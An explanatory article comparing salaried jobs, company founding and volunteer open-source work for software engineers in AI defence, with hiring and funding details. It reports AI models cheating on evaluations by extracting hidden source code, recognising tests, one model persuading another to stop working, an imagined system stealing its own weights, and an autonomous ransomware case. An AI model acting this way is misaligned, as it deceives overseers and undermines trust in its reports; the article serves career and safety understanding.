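# Software engineers in AI defence: employment, founding a company and volunteer open-source work compared

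## What AI defence work is and the three ways of doing it

AI defence is the technical work of preventing, detecting or limiting harm from artificial intelligence. The harm may come from people who misuse AI systems or from systems that act against the intent of their users or developers. Software engineers do much of this work, whether as salaried employees, as founders of companies or nonprofits, or as unpaid contributors to open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change.

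AI defence work may be called AI safety, AI security or simply cybersecurity. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours warns in *AI safety technical research* that a lot of relevant research isn't labelled as safety. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide technical safety research into four areas, all of which AI defence draws on: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and making society resilient to the failures that still happen. They made resilience a separate area only in 2026, because the growth in misuse and malfunctions had persuaded them that prevention alone was not enough.

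### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system, such as fraud or a cyberattack. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish the two by the adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Their example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checking, although the system "knows" they are wrong. They use "know" very loosely, to cover both a bias picked up in training and deliberate concealment.

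Suppose fraudsters are using AI to write messages that impersonate a bank's staff. An engineer working on misuse collects fraudulent and honest messages, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a new message is fraudulent, and chooses the score above which the bank blocks a message or passes it to a human. Lowering this threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest messages. When the fraudsters change their wording, the engineer retrains the classifier.

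An engineer working on misalignment might test whether a model deceives its users. One way is to check that the model answers a question correctly when it has nothing to gain from a false answer, then ask the same question where a false answer earns a better score. For example, the model might play a sales assistant whom a customer asks about a defect. A changed answer is evidence of deception, whereas a model that is wrong both times may lack the information. However, a model may recognise the test. According to Casper and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 voiced awareness of being evaluated so often that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

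Real cases mix the two. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also set aside plain mistakes, such as an AI running a power grid that overloads a line because it has no information about overdue maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering can prevent many of these mistakes, since nobody is working against the engineer.

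Progress on one problem can worsen the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to those who want to cause great harm. Their argument concerns future systems with general, roughly human-level abilities, and they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Still, it gives engineers a reason to ask which of the two problems a project reduces.

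### The main kinds of work

Model evaluation means measuring what a model can do and what it tends to do. The deception test is one example. Another is trying to get an unreleased model to help with a simulated attack, so that the developer can add safeguards before release if the model is capable of helping.

Misuse detection deals with systems already in use, like the fraud detector. According to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026), Anthropic used AI to detect and stop an espionage campaign that relied on AI for much of the attack, though the attackers were faster.

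Securing labs and model weights is closer to traditional security engineering. The difference is that a lab's researchers need to work with the model every day, even though the lab wants very few people to be able to access the weights on their own. Engineers therefore have to build and harden interfaces that let researchers do normal machine-learning work without that access.

The fastest growth has been in finding software flaws. Casper and colleagues report that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Fixing flaws is harder than finding them. In tests for a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI identified 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most of the measures that OpenAI's *defense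 factory playbook* recommends to security teams concern what happens after a flaw is found: whether engineers can trust the finding, where findings stall before they reach someone who can fix them, and whether the fix removes the flaw without breaking the service.

Research tooling is the software that other defenders run. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit helps evaluators test AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) in isolated environments.

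### Technology that favours defenders

Some technologies help defenders more than attackers, and people can choose to build those first. Writers in effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, call this idea differential technology development. A group of Oxford researchers set it out in 2022. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, renamed it d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. He was partly answering the "effective accelerationists", who wanted to speed up nearly all technology.

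Buterin argues that defence supports freedom as well as safety, because free societies need less coercion to protect themselves where defence is easy. A more secure internet gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers. His physical example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it easier to defend. He concedes that technologies can't be sorted perfectly into offensive and defensive, and that one technology may play different roles at different times.

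The objection Buterin found most compelling was that engineers may not have time to build all the defences they want. They might if very powerful AI is fifty years away, but if it is three years away, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin (2025) partly accepted this in *d/acc*, where he supported legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He regards both as stopgaps that allow more time to develop defensive technology, so the objection bears more on how urgently to build defences than on whether to build them.

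Buterin also pointed out that decentralised tools have no central point of control, which is often what lets a business charge money. Some open-source companies manage anyway. Other important projects need continuing outside support, and Buterin has spent years designing ways to fund them. Investors have also tried the commercial route. In a "defensive acceleration" programme that 80,000 Hours advertised alongside its interview with Buterin, the startup investor Entrepreneur First paid would-be founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

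### Dual use

A tool or skill is dual-use if it serves attackers as well as defenders. The standard example is a program that finds flaws in code. The owner of the code can run it and patch what it finds, but an attacker can run it on the same code and break in before the patch arrives. In the DARPA tests, machines found 77% of the flaws and patched 61%, and the risk lies in the flaws they found but did not fix.

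It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A defender has to find and patch every flaw because an attacker needs only one, but most attacks take several steps, and each step is a chance to catch the intruder. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gives further reasons for pessimism, including slow patching in places like hospitals and attackers' freedom to fail and try again. It also reports live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended systems under shared rules. Under stricter definitions of a successful defence, which required the service to stay available, it found no statistically significant difference between the two sides. Although the contests were much more orderly than a hospital network, this result is evidence against an inevitable attacker's advantage. It is weaker evidence that the two sides are equal.

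Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers engineers a more useful question, which is how much a skill helps defenders compared with attackers. The company, which develops AI models, suspects that triage, detection and hardening help defenders disproportionately, while exploitation and evasion tend to favour attackers. It proposes training a model on defensive skills and measuring how much each side gains. This is still a hypothesis, but the experiment would measure whether work is defensive, which people usually judge by its intentions.

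Researchers who build AI agents for breaking into systems mostly say they want to prepare defenders, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), and often add that their prototypes work too poorly for real criminals. That second claim can soon go out of date. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still stated that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. By July the security firm Sysdig had documented a fully autonomous ransomware operation, according to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed another autonomous incident, and OpenAI then acknowledged that one of its unpublished models was involved. The damage came from defence work, because OpenAI had been running the model in an internal evaluation with its refusals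 of cyber requests turned down.

Withholding tools has a downside too, because helpful and harmful requests often look alike. A model that refuses every question about hacking also refuses to help someone who is trying to patch a server.

### Who decides and who pays

Two questions separate the three paths: who decides what the engineer works on, and who pays for the work.

| Path | Who decides | Who pays |
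|---|---|---|
| Salaried job | The employer | The employer, through an agreed wage |
| Founding an organisation | The founder, within limits that a board, investors or donors set | Customers, investors or donors whom the founder has to win over |
| Volunteer open-source work | The volunteer, within what the project will accept | Nobody; the volunteer lives on other income |

A project's maintainers usually decide which contributions it accepts. They review changes, fix bugs and publish releases, and may be volunteers too.

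The paths cannot be reliably ranked on a single scale from safe and supervised to risky and free. Labour statisticians have the same problem when they classify workers. Michael Frosch describes a classification that arranges the same ten categories of worker in two separate hierarchies, one by authority and one by economic risk, because authority and risk do not always increase together. Several common arrangements in AI defence are hard to classify for the same reason.

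An engineer whose company pays her to maintain an open-source tool has a salaried job, even if she reviews the same changes as an unpaid colleague on the same project. The International Labour Organization counts work as volunteering only if it is unpaid, non-compulsory and for others. Hunter (2016), in *19th ICLS Resolution on Statistics of Work, employment and labour underutilization*, notes that this excludes anything done during paid working time, or during paid leave that an employer grants for volunteering. The engineer may decide how to develop the tool, but her employer can move her to other work. If she also works on the tool in her own time, those hours are volunteer work.

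A nonprofit's salaried founder belongs with the founders because they chose the problem and raised the money for their own wage, which stops if donors stop giving. A board can usually dismiss them, though, and a single large donor can influence their work a good deal. An executive whom the board hires five years later to run an organisation with steady funding is much closer to an employee.

A researcher living on a personal grant is harder to classify, because they have no employer but receive too much money for the work to count as unpaid. Their position resembles founding an organisation with one member, since they propose the project, persuade a funder and have to do it again when the grant runs out. If a university receives the grant and hires the researcher, it is a job. Some grants don't cover living costs. Those from Thinking Machines Lab, for example, provide up to $50,000 in credits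 for the company's own model-training service. Someone who wins one and has no other pay for the project is still a volunteer.

A volunteer who takes donations can still count as a volunteer under the labour organisation's definition, which allows a small stipend if it stays below one third of local market wages. If similar work pays $90 an hour locally, the limit is $30. A maintainer who works ten hours a week and receives $400 a month gets about $9 an hour and remains a volunteer. At $2,000 a month, the maintainer gets about $46 an hour and is running a small business. The statisticians had expenses and living costs in mind rather than online sponsorship, so applying their rule to donations stretches it a little. Conditions on the money also matter, because a sponsor who gives on condition that a certain feature comes first gains some control over what the maintainer works on.

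### Income, influence and career risk

Income means what a path pays over several years, including any equity (an ownership share in a company, usually earned over time). A single year's income is misleading because a founder's money may arrive late or never. Unpaid work also costs the volunteer what the same hours would have earned elsewhere.

Influence here means counterfactual influence, the difference between what happens if a person does the work and what would have happened otherwise. If a volunteer fixes a flaw in March that a company's security team would have fixed in April, the volunteer's influence is a month of protection. If a lab hires one engineer and would otherwise have hired another nearly as good, the influence is the difference between their work at the lab, plus the effect of whatever the other engineer does instead. Influence can also be negative. 80,000 Hours lists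 a real risk of doing harm among the drawbacks of safety research, a field where people disagree so sharply about methods that some believe a rival approach makes things worse.

Career risk is the chance that a choice leaves a person with worse work, reputation, health or options later. It differs from low income. A founder whose company fails after two unpaid years has lost money but may be easier to hire than before. A well-paid employee can find after several years that no other employer wants the skills they learned in the job.

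## Salaried jobs: who hires engineers and how they choose

Four kinds of employer hire engineers for AI defence: frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models), outside evaluators and research groups, government bodies, and security firms. The daily work overlaps a good deal. An engineer who runs cloud servers, for example, could work for any of them. The employers differ more in who chooses the problems and how much of the work outsiders can see.

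### Frontier labs

At a frontier lab, researching safety measures and putting them into products are separate jobs. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that trains safety researchers, drew this distinction after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Researchers try out new ideas, and implementation engineers add the successful ones to the product. Each change has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

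People outside the labs can't practise implementation work because they have no access to the production systems. The work also takes senior engineering skills that usually come from years in industry. Labs therefore fill most implementation jobs from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems. An outsider's most likely way into such a job may be to join a lab as an ordinary engineer and transfer internally, though people in the field disagree about whether joining a lab does good.

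Research jobs are more open to outsiders, especially people who specialise in an area such as evaluating language models. 80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry out the research. Most leads have a PhD. Many contributors are software engineers, and strong engineers can apply without a machine-learning background, although having one helps.

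Engineers can also enter the field through security work. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of published material on hiring in the field. It cites an analysis in which nearly half the lab positions on 80,000 Hours' job board required information-security skills. The board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers worth promoting, so the share across all lab jobs is probably much lower.

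In all these jobs, the company sets the agenda and decides what to publish. Labs release safety research and reports on new models, but an implementation engineer's work mostly stays inside the product, and labs have good reason to say little about how they protect their model weights.

### Outside evaluators and research groups

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Beth Barnes started after leaving OpenAI in 2022. It had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Business Insider visit to METR's office. It is best known for measuring AI systems' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. The time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months over six years.

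METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes the job of running such tests. The engineer connects a new model to METR's agent software, sets it to work on the tasks and checks the results by reading the transcripts closely, because a bug in a task can make a capable model fail and a model can pass by cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated repeatedly, sometimes by extracting hidden source code to find the right answer. The engineer then writes up the findings for labs' own reports, for regulators and for the public, and improves the software to make the next round faster.

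For this job METR requires solid engineering, speed and close attention to detail, and treats an understanding of research as a bonus. Earlier openings put more weight on creating the tests. For example, METR wanted a *Senior Software Engineer* to write suites of tasks, build the systems that run them and develop AI agents to attempt them.

Other engineers maintain the computing systems. In one current opening, METR (2026) asks for at least eight years of professional experience with cloud infrastructure. The engineer manages many thousands of isolated programs running at once, as well as the networks, code deployment and staff access to all of these. Familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" is optional, and an experienced infrastructure engineer could do most of the job from the first day without having read any alignment research.

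METR chooses its own research questions and is funded by donations, so its staff do not work for paying customers. It refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees, but it accepts computing power from the companies and needs their cooperation to test unreleased models.

They can also publish conclusions a lab may not like. In March 2026, METR released a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In February, it had explained how it protects the confidential information labs share with it, so an engineer there may well know things they can't publish.

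Redwood Research, another nonprofit, works on control, which means finding ways to stop an AI system from causing harm even if it is unsafe. OpenAI invited Redwood and METR to help investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model was apparently trying to get the answers to a test. Apollo Research grew out of the MATS fellowship. Engineers at groups like these design and run experiments, so research judgement matters more than in METR's infrastructure job.

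### Government bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and builds the tools for doing so. METR's infrastructure engineers, for example, deploy Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software, so an engineer at the institute can affect how other organisations test models without working with them directly.

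The government sets the institute's purpose and can change it. In February 2025 it renamed the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and told it to concentrate on security and crime. The institute publishes many of its tools and findings, but it has to hold back details that would help an attacker or that a lab disclosed in confidence.

Zurek notes that some jobs in public institutions require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, which excludes many otherwise suitable people. METR can hire non-US citizens more easily because, as a nonprofit, it can usually sponsor a US work visa without going through the annual lottery.

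### Security firms

Security firms protect their customers' software, networks or AI systems, so customers largely determine what the firms' engineers work on. One engineer might write rules that detect intrusions, while another tests whether an attacker can trick a customer's AI agent into handing over files. Firms publish research on new attacks, such as Sysdig's account of the autonomous ransomware operation, partly because it brings in business. They usually keep what their engineers see inside a customer's network private.

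Ordinary security or infrastructure experience is a natural background for these jobs, and applicants don't need a view on misalignment. The skills are also useful at labs and some regulators. Zurek found very few programmes that train people for AI security, although people in the field have wanted more security experts since at least 2023. She is unsure how long this demand will last, given how good Anthropic's Mythos models have become at security work.

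### How employers choose

METR sets out its hiring process more fully than most. According to METR's *Careers*, a candidate can expect some combination of these steps:

1. A code screen, to check basic programming.
2. One or more take-home work tests.
3. Technical interviews or assessments.
4. Behavioural interviews.
5. A trial in the office, typically lasting about two days.

METR pays for the work tests and the trial, subject to visa rules, and covers travel. It tells applicants in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it judges them primarily on the tests and is flexible about the in-person trial. This helps engineers who can do the job but have no publications or well-known employer.

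The trial seems to have become shorter. METR's general application form, from January 2023, describes an ideal trial of one to four weeks. Most people with a full-time job can manage a two-day trial, but few can take a month off for one.

Employers disagree about how long a trial should be. Some told MATS that even a three-month fellowship project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. It takes longer to find out how someone will work alone than whether they can write good code. Other employers wanted four-week trials devoted purely to assessment, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

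Hiring managers have also described the kind of ability they want in terms that an engineer can test at home. 80,000 Hours quotes two of them:

- Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview a would-be research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared its interests.
- An Anthropic hiring manager wanted to interview anyone who could, within a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

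Both statements date from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents could do much of the programming. Reproducing a paper is still a good way to find out whether one enjoys the work, but it is now weaker evidence of skill unless the candidate can explain what went wrong and how they noticed.

In the MATS interviews, a recommendation from someone who had worked with the candidate and whose standards the employer already knew counted for more than credentials, job interviews or publications. Ordinary academic references helped little because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Relying on personal recommendations is understandable for a small employer that can't risk a bad hire, but it favours people who already know someone in the field, and an engineer from a bank or a games studio usually doesn't.

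An engineer can get such a recommendation before being hired permanently, through a temporary role or contract work. METR's *Platform engineer intern* advertised a placement from August to December 2026 that could turn into a full-time job, and said that learning quickly mattered more than experience with every tool it listed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the organisation moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into permanent posts.

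### Fellowships

Fellowships are the usual way into the research side. A fellow spends several months on a project under an experienced mentor, who can then tell employers what the fellow is like to work with. MATS is one of the best known. Another, Astra, runs for about six months.

Zurek's research, unpublished when she wrote, found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some receive thousands of applications per round, which leaves reviewers little time for each. Many still take fewer people than they have room for. Even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well, so these programmes probably reject a fair number of people who would have done well. Programmes that look alike may also use different criteria, so a rejection from MATS is only weak evidence about a candidate's chances at Astra.

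MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. Zurek doubts that most fellowships do as well, because MATS is prestigious. MATS is also so selective that many of its participants would have found a job without it, so the training can't account for the full 80%.

Fellowships suit software engineers who want to do research. They help less with implementation jobs at labs, which mostly go to existing staff, or with infrastructure jobs, where employers want years of experience. An engineer who has worked on cloud systems for eight years may do better to apply directly.

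### A shortage of people and a surplus of applicants

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate counts staff at organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out some academics and most of the security engineers whose work falls under AI defence. Zurek looked for a reliable count for 2026 and found none. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone working on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

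Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field in 2025. Some will attend more than one programme or never look for a job in safety, and the field has grown since 2025, but there is clearly no lack of people trying to get in.

Employers nonetheless say they can't find enough staff. Barnes told Business Insider that METR's main constraint was people rather than money, and that she would like the team to be many times larger. Her colleague Neev Parikh said the shortage already limited how many questions they could study, particularly about how models reason internally, and that he would be happy to see the field grow tenfold. Yet two months earlier, METR had credited strong interest from candidates for its recent hires, several of them from top PhD programmes.

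Employers are short of experienced people, while most applicants are juniors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. For example, a group with four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors has room for twelve, whether fifty people apply or five thousand. Hiring one more senior researcher would make room for three more juniors.

Groups in this position hire people who need almost no supervision and turn down others who might have become just as good with a year of help. 80,000 Hours gives the same explanation for why these jobs are hard to get. Zurek says that research managers are particularly scarce and that a good one need not be a great researcher. An experienced engineering manager who can learn enough of the science might therefore be more useful to such a group than another strong programmer.

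The evidence for this explanation is decent, but the sources are not independent of each other. MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study. Zurek agrees with them, but says that much of her own material comes from MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd. But MATS's main business is training newcomers, so it has little to gain from reporting that the field's greatest shortage is not of newcomers.

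Supervision is not the only constraint on hiring. Some larger organisations told MATS that they had the capacity to take on more people but were prevented by internal headcount limits. METR also competes with the labs for experienced staff, and it offers similar salaries but no equity. Its president, Chris Painter, thinks more lab employees might join if governments established a clear regulatory system, in which outside evaluators would presumably have a settled role.

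### Looking for engineers in consultancies

Another possibility is that capable people work in places where safety organisations rarely look. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tested this on IT consultancies in *How much technical talent is there?*, which was funded by Coefficient Giving. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning consulting and together employed about 3.27 million people. To estimate how many of those employees had the research skills for safety work, they scored LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and language models, and calibrated the scores against 585 profiles that two people had rated by hand.

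Their median estimate was 1,121 people, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The share was far higher in some smaller firms. They detected nobody in 126 of the 403 firms, while 81 firms accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total.

The interval is wide because the estimate depends heavily on how rare the researchers assumed people with these skills to be. On the test profiles, the method wrongly flagged about 7% of the people who lacked the skills. At that rate, a simple count across 3.27 million employees would include about 240,000 false alarms. Applied to Anthropic with the same assumptions, the method found nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 staff, a figure the researchers themselves call implausibly low. The consultancy estimate is best read as probably hundreds of people, perhaps a few thousand.

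The researchers also tested some firms on real work. They approached 97 firms, 57 of which were not among the consultancies they had identified. Twenty applied, and eight did a three-day trial in July and August 2025. The task was to extend a method for removing dangerous information from a model so that it worked in stages, and to integrate the result into an existing evaluation codebase. Three firms scored above 90% and received a full recommendation, two received a conditional one, and three failed.

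It is encouraging that five of the eight firms passed, but all eight had volunteered and then been selected. The trial shows that firms able to do this work exist, but gives little evidence of how common they are. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also attempted the task and failed all sixteen runs, scoring 30 to 40%. That comparison is now out of date. METR says its time-horizon tests are close to saturation, meaning that the newest models complete nearly all the tasks.

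Even the highly competent consultancies preferred someone from outside, such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the outcome and direct the research. Safety groups could hire them to run more experiments, but the groups' senior staff, who are already in short supply, would have to direct the work. Smaller firms also tended to say they had no spare capacity, and larger ones had minimum contract sizes.

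### What AI tools do to the demand

Managers told MATS that AI agents had so far raised the standard they expect of people, although agents might have been expected to ease the shortage by doing junior work. Senior engineers notice and correct an agent's bad designs, while junior engineers often accept them and somebody has to rewrite the work later.

Most of the technical organisations interviewed still wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. They expected to need fewer juniors for this within two to five years, and more people who can choose a promising question and check an AI system's work. Most people learned those skills in junior jobs, so a new graduate can't simply wait to become senior. MATS suggests having fellows work in large shared codebases, where they would have to navigate other people's code, propose changes and coordinate with a team.

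## Founding an organisation: companies, nonprofits and their funders

Engineers who can't get a suitable job, or who see a gap that no employer is filling, can start their own organisation, though this isn't always the best way to fill the gap. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving, the field's main grantmaker, advises people who want money to start something in AI safety to talk first to those already working on the problem, because an existing organisation may have the expertise and relationships to do the work better. It will also consider funding a new team inside an existing organisation.

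### Choosing a legal form

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders. Investors buy shares hoping to sell them for much more when the company is bought or joins a stock market. Venture capital funds, which back young companies that might grow very fast, usually negotiate a board seat, a veto over decisions such as a sale, and the right to get their money back before the founders are paid. The directors have a legal duty to the shareholders, so a founder who wants to refuse a profitable contract on safety grounds has to argue that refusing is good for the business.

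A public benefit corporation also has shareholders and can pay them profits, but its charter names a public benefit. In Delaware, where most venture-backed US startups incorporate, the directors must balance the shareholders' returns against that benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. One commenter on *There should be more alignment-driven startups* recommends this form for any company with a purpose beyond profit, having seen several fail because the founders' personal goals differed from their duties to investors. The form allows a founder to turn down harmful work, but the protection is fairly weak. Directors have wide discretion in how they strike the balance and are rarely forced to turn such work down, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, and investors who control the board can replace the directors.

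Nobody owns a nonprofit, so its founders can't sell it and its donors can't ask for a return, but donors can restrict what their money is used for. Coefficient Giving has made both restricted and unrestricted grants to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million in October 2026 as general support, which Epoch can spend as it thinks best. A grant of $2.74 million in March was for a public tracker of data centres, and one of $600,000 in July was for computing.

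The legal form also limits who can provide the money. Venture funds can't make a profit from a nonprofit. Coefficient Giving is best placed to fund nonprofits. It warns that funding public benefit corporations will take longer, and it doesn't expect to fund other for-profits. Shareholders can later vote to turn a company into a public benefit corporation, but charity law makes it very hard to move a nonprofit's assets into private hands. Undecided founders can put off the choice, because some funders give early grants to individuals.

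### The first two years of a company

The founders of a company need to find customers who have both a problem and a budget, which rules out a lot of ideas in AI safety. Jacques Thibodeau was co-founding Coordinal Research, which aimed to automate safety research, when he wrote *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (2025). He said it isn't easy to find a market outside cybersecurity and evaluations that is big enough and also matters for safety.

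Many people look for a co-founder and an idea at the same time. Coordinal's team formed at Catalyze, an incubator for AI safety organisations, according to the team's funding pitch on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* presents the participants in Catalyze's London programme of winter 2024/25, which accepted both for-profit and nonprofit founders. Co-founders of a company normally earn their shares over about four years, so a co-founder who leaves after six months doesn't keep half the company.

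The first investment often comes through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity). The investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells some at an agreed price. An investor who puts in $250,000 under a SAFE that caps the company's value at $5 million is entitled to at least 5% of the company. If a venture fund then buys 20% of the company, the first investor's 5% shrinks to 4% and the founders' 95% to 76%. Founders like SAFEs because they are quick to sign and usually give the investor no board seat.

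A first investment of $250,000 lasts a little over eleven months if each of two founders costs the company $9,000 a month, which is low for San Francisco, and computing costs another $4,000. In that time the founders need to find a first customer, typically one that agrees to a short paid trial, and then turn the trial into a contract or use it to persuade bigger investors. A startup usually makes its first hires after that second investment. It can offer them equity to make up for a lower salary, although the equity may turn out to be worthless.

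A public benefit corporation goes through the same stages, but it can also apply for Coefficient Giving's grants while it looks for customers.

### The first two years of a nonprofit

A nonprofit's founders start with what funders call a theory of change, an account of how the work would reduce harm, step by step. Coefficient Giving wants a compelling one and warns founders that they will have little feedback on whether it is right. A nonprofit has no revenue to show that its approach is working, and nobody can directly observe a catastrophe that didn't happen.

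The first grant may be very small. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs, and that many institutional funders don't make grants of that size. Other funders offer larger grants. For example, Foresight Institute's 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, typically awards $30,000 to $100,000, and Foresight takes about three months to review applications. A founder who receives $60,000 and spends $9,000 a month will run out of money in less than seven months, and has to apply for the next grant before the end of the fourth month to avoid a gap.

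A founder can start without a legal entity. For larger grants, many use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money and handles the project's accounts. In the second year a promising project might get a grant of several million dollars and hire its first staff. The nonprofit can't offer them equity, so it has to compete on salary and purpose. Coefficient Giving says that low pay is usually a solvable problem, and that it wants budgets large enough for founders to be paid properly and to compete for top talent.

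### Programmes for founders

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* seeks "philanthropic founders" to build things that markets won't provide. It compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators. The programme pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders. Applicants may not get a reply, and an automatic filter removes proposals that appear to be AI-generated.

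Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses more than 25 AI safety organisations, offers founders a place to work instead of money. It looks for founders who have already chosen and tested an idea, and it expects most of them to arrive with funding. Seldon Labs runs an accelerator in San Francisco for companies in AI security and assurance. It raised money for its second group through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) in Seldon itself, with any returns going to the funder's balance on Manifund.

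| Programme | What founders get | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Project Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months | Usually a research or planning grant; no legal entity needed |
| Project Tailwind, seed | $2 million to $20 million for 18 to 36 months | A legal entity, or readiness to set one up, or a fiscal sponsor |
| Project Tailwind, scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | A world-class founding team or a strong track record |
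| Foresight Institute's nodes | Typically $30,000 to $100,000, with computing and an office in San Francisco or Berlin | Strong preference for people who work there in person; for-profits must explain why they need a grant |
| Constellation Founders Residency | Six months of desks, advice and introductions to funders | No equity taken and no direct funding; three to six teams, at least three days a week |
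| Seldon Labs, second group | In-person support from January to April 2026 | Five to ten teams |

LessWrong's *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship* lists dozens of incubators, investors and fiscal sponsors, including the Anthology Fund, which Anthropic backs. Governments also make grants. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, which set up the Alignment Project in 2025, the project has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 recipients. If all the money went to those 60, they would get an average of £450,000 each. Anthropic also backs the Alignment Project, so a founder who wants complete independence from the labs has to check where a funder's money comes from.

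Funding is plentiful but comes from few sources. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, projected that the teams would make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from their main funding partner, Good Ventures. According to the post, the scarce resource is staff who can assess proposals. One commenter doubted this and named five organisations, including METR, that could make good use of another $10 million. A grantmaker replied that good groups can still go short because they want money from other funders to be less dependent, because they would spend the extra money on less valuable work, or because they are waiting for someone to review their case. Since a slow answer may only reflect a wait for review, it is weak evidence against an idea.

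Coefficient Giving has also been putting more effort into deciding which organisations should exist and recruiting people to found them. Its examples include a public scorecard of AI companies and more specialised auditors. This is a good opportunity for a capable engineer who has no idea for an organisation, but a founder recruited this way has less freedom than one might expect a founder to have. EA Funds set up its new fund partly because it wanted more funding to be open to different kinds of projects.

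### What became of four organisations

Irregular tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo started it in Israel in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Its engineers put a model in a realistic simulated network, record what happens inside both, and add or remove defences to see which work. In one simulation of a critical security task, a model concluded that it had done enough work and persuaded a second model to pause too.

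Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes the company's mission as protecting the world as AI systems become more capable. Its first customers were AI labs. In Sequoia Capital's *Securing the AI Frontier*, a friendly interview by one of Irregular's investors, Lahav says that the labs meet new problems first, so working with them shows the company what other businesses will need six to 24 months later. CTech reported that Sequoia invested $30 million and that a second round of about $50 million followed within weeks. By then, Irregular (2025) was announcing annual revenue in the millions.

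Irregular still does what it set out to do, but its position has become more awkward. According to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), it has been at the centre of hacking allegations against its customers Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google. Because it depends on the labs' fees, it also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them, whatever it finds in their models.

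METR, by contrast, began as ARC Evals, a small project inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. The team first tested whether a model could survive on its own by renting servers, earning money and copying itself. A program repeatedly prompted the model for its next action and carried out the action if it was safe. If the model sent someone an email, a researcher intercepted it and wrote the reply. The team also considered drawing up voluntary safety standards and certifying companies that met them.

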